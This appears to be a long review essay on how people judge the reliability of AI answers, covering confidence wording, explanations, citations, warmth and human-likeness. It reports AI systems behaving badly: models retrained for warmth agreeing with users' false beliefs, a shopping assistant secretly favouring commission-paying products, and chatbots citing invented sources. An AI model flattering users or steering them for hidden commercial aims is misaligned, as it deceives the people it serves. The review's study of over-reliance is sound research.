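In the laboratory, people often learn which cues work. Psychologists have run many experiments in which people predict an outcome from several cues and find out after each prediction whether they were right. Scholten and colleagues report that people new to such a task at first follow the cues that stand out rather than the most valid ones. With repeated feedback, they come closer to giving each cue the right weight. Scholten and colleagues fitted a model of this process to the choices and response times from two earlier experiments. The model could describe people's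 progress from knowing nothing to a nearly perfect grasp of the task.

Starting with the wrong cue is therefore normal, and feedback on every prediction can correct it. AI users rarely get such regular feedback. In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, most users continued without asking for support for the answer or disputing it. Some may have checked it elsewhere, but those who didn't would have learned nothing from any errors in it.

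Checking can even strengthen trust in a bad cue if people check selectively. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 in an assured tone and 30 in a hesitant one, and 80% of each kind are correct. A user who checks only the hesitant answers will find 6 errors and miss the 14 among the assured answers. Because every error she knows about came in a hesitant tone, she will probably conclude that assured answers are more reliable, although both kinds are equally accurate.

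Feedback may also come too late or not at all. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the examples of college admissions, long-term investments and matchmaking, where it may take a long time to find out whether a prediction was right. A college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice will never see how that applicant would have done there, so it can learn about the model's mistakes only among the students it admits.

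The kind of feedback also matters. Karelaia and Hogarth compared studies in which people learned over several rounds, and found that information about how the cues relate to the outcome helped most, while hearing only the outcome helped less. For a chatbot user, this suggests that "answers with broken citations are usually wrong" would be a more useful lesson than "that answer was wrong", which leaves her to work out which of its features were signs of the error.

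### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

People who can't check a system's answers can still compare them with their own. Lu and Yin tested whether people use this agreement to judge a system's reliability. In their first experiment, 301 people recruited online predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Nobody learned whether any prediction was right.

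The first 20 tasks were ones about which people in a pilot study had felt confident. Most people in the pilot had been right on 14 of these tasks and wrong on 6. Lu and Yin used this to create three models that were equally accurate but agreed with people to different degrees:

| Model's planned agreement with the majority | Right where the majority was right | Right where the majority was wrong | Accuracy |
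|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 70% |
| 70% | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 70% |
| 40% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 70% |

All three models then made identical predictions on 10 further tasks that people tended to be unsure about. Participants who had used the most agreeable model followed these predictions more often than those who had used the least agreeable one. When their own answer differed from the model's, they also switched to the model's answer more often, by about half a standard deviation. Agreement increased reliance whether the model was right or wrong. Participants with a more agreeable model also thought it more accurate, competent and understandable, and said they trusted it more.

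Agreement can be a valid cue if the user is good at the task. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and her errors are unrelated to the assistant's. If the assistant is also right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of questions, because they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If it is right only 60% of the time, they will agree on 58%, and she could well notice that 24-point difference. A novice who is right 55% of the time will agree with the better assistant on 54% of questions and with the worse one on 51%, so agreement is almost useless to her as a cue. This supports Liao and Sundar's view that judging reliability by agreement may be unfounded for novices but acceptable for experts.

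The calculation depends on the user's errors being unrelated to the assistant's. If the two make the same mistakes, they will agree on those too, and even an expert will overrate the assistant. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models whose strengths complement their own. An assistant can help a user most where she is wrong, but if she is also confident, she is likely to count its disagreement against it.

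People can set this rule aside when they have better information. In a second experiment, with 466 new participants, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 tasks that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Reliance then depended mainly on this figure, and how often participants had agreed with the model no longer had a significant effect. This is encouraging, though it required someone to know the model's accuracy and disclose it. Lu and Yin also caution that people who look only at overall accuracy may ignore useful information in where they and the model agree.

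A third experiment showed that people's reliance on a model depends on which tasks they agree with it on, as well as how many. Disagreement on tasks participants felt confident about reduced their reliance if they had mostly agreed with the model on other tasks they felt confident about, but not if they had mostly agreed with it on tasks they were unsure about.

### What users can detect without help

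Users can be misled by some cues and still respond to a system's actual reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 publications and found that people who had no special help generally trust reliable systems more. Many of these studies varied reliability deliberately. In one, different groups used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. In another, the same people used a system as its reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%.

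People's reactions also depended on the kind of failure. In one experiment, a temporary malfunction lowered both trust and performance, but both soon recovered. A persistent malfunction lowered trust but not performance. The experimenters suggested that users worked harder and used their own skill to make up for the system's failings. Another study found that false alarms reduced perceived trustworthiness more than missed detections did. That may be a poor way to weigh errors when a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as it often does in screening for disease.

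These results fit with Lu and Yin's. Participants in their first experiment had no information about whether the model was right, so they judged it by whether it agreed with them. People who can observe a system's performance have a far better cue than agreement.

The survey's result is weaker than it may sound, because the studies most often measured calibration by comparing average trust in a more reliable system with average trust in a less reliable one. A difference in the right direction shows that people can rank the systems, but not that they trust either by the right amount. With enough participants, even a 4-point difference in trust between systems that are 80% and 50% reliable would pass this test. None of the 96 publications reported a field study, and only a few included expert participants, so the survey provides little evidence about people who use a system for months as part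 of their work.

People can also generalize too broadly from a real failure. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which one inaccurate system led participants to trust similar systems less and check them more often, even though those systems worked independently.

Judging individual answers is harder still. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a user has to decide whether a system is trustworthy in general and also, if its documentation reports a 5% error rate, whether a particular recommendation is one of the errors. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, likewise notes that it is hard to estimate how far to trust a single piece of advice, especially without feedback on the system's performance. Even feedback may not help, because a model can perform differently on cases unlike those the feedback covered.

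## Which features of an answer raise trust without raising accuracy?

A user judging a single answer often has little evidence beyond its text. Researchers have varied how confident the text sounds, how long it is, and whether it gives reasons or cites sources, to see whether these features make people trust the answer more and whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A feature that raises trust without improving this ability also makes people more likely to believe wrong answers.

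People are poor at judging whether even ordinary AI answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 participants each read 40 answers, with the explanations that language models wrote by default, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. Newer systems have since replaced all three. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, and most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers.

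Steyvers and colleagues measured resolution by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often a participant gave the right answer the higher estimate. Guessing would score 50%. Participants averaged 59% or 60%, depending on the model. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which users don't see, scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached people who read the explanations.

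### Confident wording

In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write each answer in one of three tones, with openings such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, participants' estimates rose as the tone became more confident. The researchers had assigned the tones without regard to whether the answers were right, so tone was no guide to accuracy, but participants had no way of knowing that.

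A confidence percentage can have the same effect as a phrase. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in each photograph from three options. Participants chose a city, saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence figure, and then chose again. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but the average confidence figure differed between groups.

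| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People gained most from the advice when the system's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Those who saw inflated confidence figures adopted wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those who saw accurate figures, a difference of about one standard deviation. Understated confidence was similarly harmful because it led people to reject correct suggestions.

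Only 26% of the people who saw inflated confidence figures recognised that the system was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. The groups used the advice very differently, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. A researcher who relied on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that the confidence figures made no difference. With 42 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

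Most research on confident wording has used English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese and tested them in English as well. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. On average, they relied on 65% of the replies that opened confidently. The rate was 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

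More hedging may not make users more careful. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge, so Japanese readers may learn less about how sure a speaker is from a phrase like "I think".

Deleting phrases like "I'm certain" wouldn't help much either. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, and that models' answers rarely include a confidence level unless someone asks for one. So an ordinary answer that doesn't mention its own reliability already sounds confident to most readers.

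Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often those answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives about 7% in English (66% × 11%) and about 12% in Japanese (79% × 15%). For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they tested, the figure in Japanese is 55%, though Meta did not officially support Japanese for that model. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Participants also saw only the opening of each reply, so they had to go by tone. They might have given tone less weight if they had seen the full answer.

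### Does a model's confidence track its accuracy?

Following a confident tone makes sense if models are right more often when they sound sure. In Rathi and colleagues' tests, this was somewhat true of GPT-4o, which answered 81% of the English exam questions correctly overall and about 89% of those it answered in strong terms. The two versions of Llama 3.1 showed no significant difference in accuracy between strong and hedged answers. These are older models, and the researchers had to prompt them with examples of sure and unsure phrases, so the results may not describe how they word answers in ordinary use.

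Newer models can do much better when a user asks for a probability. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 99 trivia questions and attach a probability to each answer. By a pairing measure like the one Steyvers and colleagues used, the probabilities scored 96% for DeepSeek Flash and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. A user who followed them could have picked out most of the errors. But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, so a few more questions could change the scores noticeably.

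The numbers also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When Meyer and colleagues kept an answer fixed and reworded the request for its probability without changing the meaning, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A user who checks only answers below that threshold would check different ones depending on the wording.

Errors in the answer key can distort such research too. Meyer and colleagues inspected every apparent mistake by hand and found that four of DeepSeek Flash's answers and three of Claude Sonnet 5's were correct but had been marked wrong because of errors in the key. When a correct answer with a high probability is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident, so studies that don't check their keys may overstate models' overconfidence.

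Some users check an answer by asking the question again, which can expose a guess but does little to expose a misconception that the model repeats every time. Meyer and colleagues tested this method by collecting three more answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the original. Agreement scored only 77% and 79% on the pairing measure. All three additional answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

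Confidence was a much worse guide on a different kind of task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and give a confidence figure. The youngest had written the most formal and cautious answer, and the oldest had joked about hockey tickets. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong matches than for right ones.

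Comparing models by their confidence would have misled a user as well. In the plainest version of the task, the results were:

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |

Lee, an independent researcher, found that the most confident model was also the least accurate. The model with the highest accuracy was among the least confident. She presents this as a case study, not an estimate of how often such failures happen. It used only three texts, which she chose because they went against the usual link between formal writing and age.

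That choice may explain much of the difference from the trivia results. A model that can't retrieve a fact may report low confidence. But when a familiar pattern points firmly to the wrong answer, it can produce both the error and high confidence in it. How well stated confidence predicts accuracy therefore depends on the type of question. A user who has seen it work on trivia has little reason to assume that it will work on judgements about people.

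### Length

Steyvers and colleagues varied length along with tone. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than replies that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The replies without an explanation had about nine words.

The extra text did not help participants spot errors. On the pairing measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare replies. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this score as if it had one. Both scores are below the 59% or 60% people achieved with ordinary explanations, probably because the arbitrary tones shifted their estimates up and down.

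These participants mostly could not make good use of a longer explanation, though someone who knew the subject might have, because it contains more to examine. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right on 33% of the questions, while the model had been right on 39% of the same ones.

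The experiment can't show whether longer answers are more accurate in everyday use, because the researchers set the length by instruction. But length may not be a dependable sign of accuracy. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. This training can make answers longer whether or not the added detail is correct. Rathi and colleagues mention a similar suggestion that models sound confident partly because people prefer confident answers.

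### Explanations

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. One participant said they would be able to rely on ChatGPT more if it gave more explanation. Participants also looked for sources and became wary when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

The researchers then tested these features in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult questions with the help of an imaginary model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity. Each participant saw a mixture of right and wrong responses, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up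 question.

A general increase in reliance could help people who trust a good system too little. But the explanations in this experiment did not make people more sceptical of wrong answers, which designers often hope explanations will do.

Self-contradictory explanations were an exception. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent, which suggests that people do use an explanation's content if the flaw is visible. But the evidence is thin. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and these contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

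A correct answer can come with a flawed explanation. Steyvers and colleagues reproduce a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity, but one of its short explanations added that collisions conserve velocity, when in fact they conserve momentum. This error could have made a reader who knew physics doubt the correct answer, while a reader who didn't know physics could have trusted the answer more because of the false reason.

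Older kinds of explanation have a mixed record too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested 274 people with explanations from explainable AI, a field that tries to make models' decisions understandable. Some explanations highlighted the features that had most influenced a decision, some showed similar examples, and some did both. None improved reliance compared with unexplained advice. People shown examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

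The effort of checking an answer may explain some of these results. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and co-authors in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when they were easy to understand. People also engaged with explanations more often when a correct decision earned them more. If that is right, a long chatbot explanation of a difficult subject does little to protect a casual user from over-reliance.

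People may also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a written explanation of how the forecasting program had arrived at them. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgements, explanations did not improve accuracy. A control with uninformative text suggested that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. When the forecasts rested on abnormal data, explanations appeared to make the models worse at flagging them as unreliable.

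Both findings need qualification. In the task where readers judged how large a forecast's error was, they were right 42% of the time with the data alone and 39% with the explanation added, but the uncertainty was wide enough to allow for a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The explanation raised confidence by only 0.11 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The readers were also language models, so the study gives reason for caution about using one model to check another, but only weak evidence about people. For people, Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Shymanski and co-authors, whose participants found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

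### Visible reasoning

Many AI systems now show the chain of steps leading to an answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice mistakes in such chains. They used GPT-4V, an older model that handles images and text, to write reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and its caption was morally acceptable. They left some chains intact and planted one kind of error in each of the others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 participants saw one chain and said whether it contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

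| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Mean trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

Trust fell by about a point when a chain of reasoning contained a contradiction or something invented, so people don't trust every text that looks like reasoning. Missing steps were much harder to notice, since a reader has to think of what should be there. They were also the most common error in the reasoning of six models that Park and colleagues examined.

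People who accepted the verdict tended to trust the system, with a correlation of 0.82, and those who agreed or trusted more were less likely to report an error. The correlation can't show which came first, because people may overlook a flaw when they like the conclusion, or they may reject the conclusion after noticing a flaw.

Park and colleagues also rewrote the chains in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, and their results on tone differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues. A confident tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, but it made people less likely to report an error. Someone with a 50% chance of reporting one after neutral wording would have a 38% chance after confident wording. Since people also reported errors in 16% of the intact chains, the confident tone may have made them less willing to object in general rather than worse at recognising faults.

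The findings on trust may conflict because the tasks differed. Steyvers and colleagues asked for the probability that a factual answer was right, and participants who didn't know the subject had little to judge by except tone and length. People usually have their own opinion on a moral question, and that opinion may affect their trust more than how sure the system sounds. Park and colleagues also didn't include a group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so their experiment can't show whether showing the reasoning raises trust.

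### Citations

Citations differ from tone and length because a user can follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people need to follow them for trust to rise. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten of their own questions on a website that returned short answers from ChatGPT4, which OpenAI has since replaced. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to relevant pages, and others saw random links from the results for other people's questions. The links appeared as numbers, and participants could see an address by moving the mouse over its number.

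Ding and colleagues found that people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy on a scale of 1 to 10, and that five citations did no better than one. The effect was small, since their statistics imply that the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Their test also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

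The results for random citations are less clear than the paper's abstract, which reports that citations raised trust even when they were random. People trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. Where participants had looked at a random citation, the average rating was 7.55, no better than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Random citations may still raise trust among people who never look at them, but the direct comparison covers only answers whose citations people inspected.

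Participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. But about 42% of participants shown citations did so at least once, so seeing one irrelevant link may have lowered their ratings of later answers too. People who checked an answer also tended to trust it less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doubt leads people to check, but a disappointing link could equally have caused the doubt.

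In Kim and colleagues' experiment, clickable sources made people rely more on Theta's correct answers and less on its wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers more, but sources were the only feature the researchers deliberately added that improved reliance in both cases. One likely reason sources had a better effect here than in Ding and colleagues' study is that participants had a specific question to get right and a source that could help them, whereas Ding and colleagues' participants only had to rate answers to questions they had made up.

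A *Columbia Journalism Review* study found that more than half of the responses from the chatbots Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken addresses, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*. Those versions are now old, and the rate may be very different today. One click reveals a dead link, but it takes more work to find that a real page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of AI search engines that found many such unsupported statements.

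### Style and polish

A fluent, well-organised answer might seem more reliable than a clumsy one, but this is difficult to test separately because better writing often also has clearer reasons and more relevant facts. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, came close to isolating this effect by giving advice in eight rhetorical styles. They asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true and say how sure they were. Participants could then request advice and revise their answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, without a language model.

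The adviser with the plainest style just stated the relevant fact. Another led the reader through it step by step, and a third asked questions. For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, for example, the third asked how Nike and ASICS were connected. Other advisers distracted the reader, left out the crucial detail or added absurdities.

Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. People became more confident in their own answers under all eight styles, but accuracy rose significantly under only five. The clearest case is the questioning style, which raised confidence but not accuracy. Accuracy rose under two other styles, but not significantly, so the evidence that they didn't help is weaker.

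How much participants liked a style of advice was a poor guide to how much it helped them. Their favorite style surrounded the relevant fact with additional context. One participant praised it as quick and uncomplicated, but it was one of two styles whose gain in accuracy was uncertain. The absurd style raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, although participants did not rank it highly and one complained about its untrustworthy details. Its advice usually contained the relevant facts among the nonsense.

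The comparison between styles is only suggestive. Each style had only five claims, none shared with another style, so some styles may have done better because their claims were easier to settle. People who asked for advice may also have started out unusually unsure, which would leave more room for their confidence to rise.

Language models can also write well while judging poorly. Lukassen and colleagues used explanations from a method that had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility, but the explanations didn't improve decisions. In Lee's study, the model that was least accurate and most confident in the plainest version of the task was also articulate about its mistakes. After Lee revealed the writers' ages, 68 of the model's 114 explanations identified its own stereotyping. A user who read only those explanations might have credited the model with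 an insight that its original answers did not show.

These studies show that people can prefer a style that does little to help them, and that text can score well for quality without being useful. None of them changed the polish of a chatbot's answer while keeping its content the same, so they don't measure how much trust polish adds by itself.

### How the cues compare

The table gives the main result for each cue. The effects are not on a common scale, because some researchers measured ratings of trust and others measured what people did.

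| Cue | Effect on trust or reliance | Relation to accuracy | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Raised trust in factual answers; no detectable effect on trust in moral judgements | Some relation in GPT-4o; none detected in Llama 3.1 | Steyvers and colleagues; Park and colleagues; Rathi and colleagues |
| Confidence as a percentage | Inflated figures raised adoption of advice from 57% to 70% | Strong on trivia in two recent models; absent or inverse in five of six models on a misleading task | Li and colleagues; Meyer and colleagues; Lee |
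| Length | Longer explanations raised trust | No improvement in telling right answers from wrong | Steyvers and colleagues |
| Explanations | Raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike | Contradictions may help people to spot errors | Kim and colleagues |
| Visible reasoning | Contradictions and inventions lowered trust by about 1 point in 7; missing steps by less | Flaws are informative if noticed, but only 39% of people reported a missing step | Park and colleagues |
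| Citations | Raised ratings slightly; clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers | Depends on whether the source exists and supports the answer | Ding and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
| Style and polish | People preferred some styles strongly; effect of polish alone not isolated | The best-liked style brought no significant gain in accuracy | Sabouri and colleagues |

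## Do warmth, agreement and a human manner mislead users about reliability?

Users also judge an AI system by the character they see in it. An assistant may seem kind because it writes "I'm here for you", loyal because it takes the user's side in a quarrel, or human because it has a face and a name. People draw two separate conclusions from signs like these, that the system is competent and that it means well.

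### Competence and good will

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, call belief in a system's competence "performance trust" and belief in its good will, including its sincerity and adherence to ethical principles, "moral trust". People can have either kind of trust without the other. A patient may think a surgeon is highly skilled but suspect her of recommending operations for the money. He may also be sure that his aunt loves him and still ignore her advice about his heart pills. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers. People strongly distrust these weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than soldiers.

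People infer good will whether or not an AI system can have any. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The inference also concerns something real, because a developer's aims affect what a system does. The shopping assistant, for example, was tuned to favour products that pay a commission.

A friendly manner is poor evidence about an AI assistant's aims. Suppose half of all shopping assistants are honest and half secretly favour certain products, and 9 in 10 of each kind greet users warmly. After a warm greeting, the chance that an assistant is honest is still 50%. Now suppose that 8 in 10 honest assistants, but only 2 in 10 of the others, will recommend a cheaper product that pays no commission when it suits the user better. A user who sees an assistant do this can raise her estimate that it is honest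 to 80%.

An assistant's character can therefore be evidence of trustworthiness when the user is relying partly on its honesty. But the evidence has to be behaviour that a dishonest system would tend to avoid, such as admitting a mistake or contradicting the user when she is wrong. Friendliness isn't evidence of honesty, because a dishonest system can be just as friendly. It also isn't evidence that the system knows anything about tax or medicine, even for someone who, like the language learner, wants a human manner for its own sake.

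### Experiments on human-likeness

Wischnewski and colleagues describe three experiments on whether people trust a system more when it seems human. The results conflict.

De Visser and co-authors asked people to find patterns in numbers with help from a computer, an avatar or a human agent. All three became less reliable during the experiment. Participants saw the more human-like agents as more trustworthy.

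Jensen and co-authors asked people to spot dangerous vehicles in a set of images. Participants could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could therefore work out how many images a person should delegate, given the aid's reliability. Delegating more than that could count as over-trust, and delegating fewer as under-trust. Participants thought the aid was more benevolent when it communicated in a more human-like way, but this did not change how much they relied on it.

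Christoforakos and co-authors, who studied trust in a robot, found no effect of human-likeness.

These experiments differed in what they changed and what they measured. De Visser and co-authors compared a computer with a human agent, and people may reasonably expect a person to make different mistakes from a machine. Jensen and co-authors changed only how an automated aid communicated. Their result also makes sense if people judge competence and good will separately. Users have no obvious reason to suspect that an aid that looks for vehicles would deceive them, so believing that it means well is no reason to give it more images. Good will could matter more in advice about money or marriage, where users may worry about whose interests the advice serves.

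Esterwood and Robert found a similar split when they tested apologies and other ways for a system to repair trust after an error. Wischnewski and colleagues report that these raised people's belief in the system's benevolence and integrity but generally left their belief in its ability unchanged. The participants were right not to change their minds about its ability, since an apology does not make the next answer any better.

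### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Chatbots are built to converse, so developers have more reason to work on their manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer changes more than its tone. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept the same facts. They then fine-tuned five language models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, by continuing their training on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

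The original and warm models then answered questions with known answers. The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap also depended on what else the user's message contained.

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
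|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the last case with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on questions alone was 7.4.

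Several checks suggest that the warm style caused the extra errors. The retrained models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop by the smallest model, so they had not become less capable overall. Their answers were shorter, but this explained little of the increase in errors. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, neutral versions of the same conversations, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

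It is less clear which part of the warm style made the models less reliable. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the replies. The rewritten replies had to use casual language and the word "we", but also reassure users and validate their feelings. Validating someone's feelings is close to agreeing with them, so the models may have learnt to give in to users from the validation rather than from the friendly tone. The experiment does not separate the two.

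The paper's title changed from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy", which fits the evidence better. Newer models have replaced all five models tested, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training that better balances warmth and accuracy.

The effects of warmth training may also depend on the examples used. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into producing harmful material, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakening. When Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the user was disagreeable and the assistant calmed things down while staying warm, the models became less vulnerable. This suggests that some of the harm comes from examples in which the assistant is warm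 and also gives in to the user. The finding concerns misuse, though, and a model that resists jailbreaks can still get facts wrong.

All these experiments compare a model with a retrained version of itself, but someone choosing between products is comparing different models. Companies that can afford a good model may also be more likely to give it a warm manner, as they may be with a polished interface. Warmer products could therefore be more accurate on average, even if making any one model warmer reduces its accuracy.

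### Does warmth raise trust?

Warmth would mislead users if it raised their trust while lowering the AI's accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiments measured accuracy. The best evidence on trust is an experiment in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In one experiment, 804 people in the United States were asked to imagine themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that all four writers were. Each participant saw one AI reply, which either took the writer's side or said the writer was wrong, in a tone that was either neutral and machine-like or warm and human-like. Participants then rated the AI from 0 to 7 on competence, with items such as "dependable" and "capable", and on good will, with items such as "truthful" and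 "considerate".

The warm tone didn't significantly affect how competent people thought the AI was, how good they thought its reply was, or whether they would use it again.

Tone did make some difference to belief in the AI's good will, but its effect depended on what the reply said. On the usual reading of the statistics, taking the user's side raised this belief by about 0.6 points when the tone was neutral and by almost nothing when it was warm. The result only just reached statistical significance. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint (2025), which has the same title as the journal article, also reported that a warm tone raised this belief by about 0.4 points, which on the same reading applies to replies that told people they were wrong. The journal article does not list that effect among its significant results.

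There is therefore good evidence that training for warmth can lower a language model's accuracy, but not that warmth makes people think the model is more competent. The experiment could still have missed a small effect of tone, since the margin of error for the effect of taking the user's side on perceived competence was about a third of a point either way. The warm replies also combined emotion, informality and personal connection, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of first-person speech. Because the replies were all written, it also can't show what effect a human voice would have.

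Warmth can mislead people even if it leaves their trust unchanged. Suppose an assistant is right 85% of the time and a user expects that. Its developer retrains it to be warmer, and its accuracy falls by 7 points to 78%. If her trust doesn't change, she now over-trusts it by 7 points. If she often writes to it when she is sad, the gap could be closer to 12 points. She would stay calibrated only if the new tone, or the errors that came with it, made her trust it less.

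Believing that an adviser is human has a clearer effect than a human-like tone. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the neutral replies and told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who believed the reply came from a person rated the adviser's competence 0.56 points higher and its good will 1.09 points higher.

Yet people who thought they were reading an AI's reply were about as likely as the other group to accept its view of whether they were in the wrong, even though they trusted it less. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which participants also reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. People who report low trust in an AI may therefore still follow its bad advice.

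### Agreement whatever the facts
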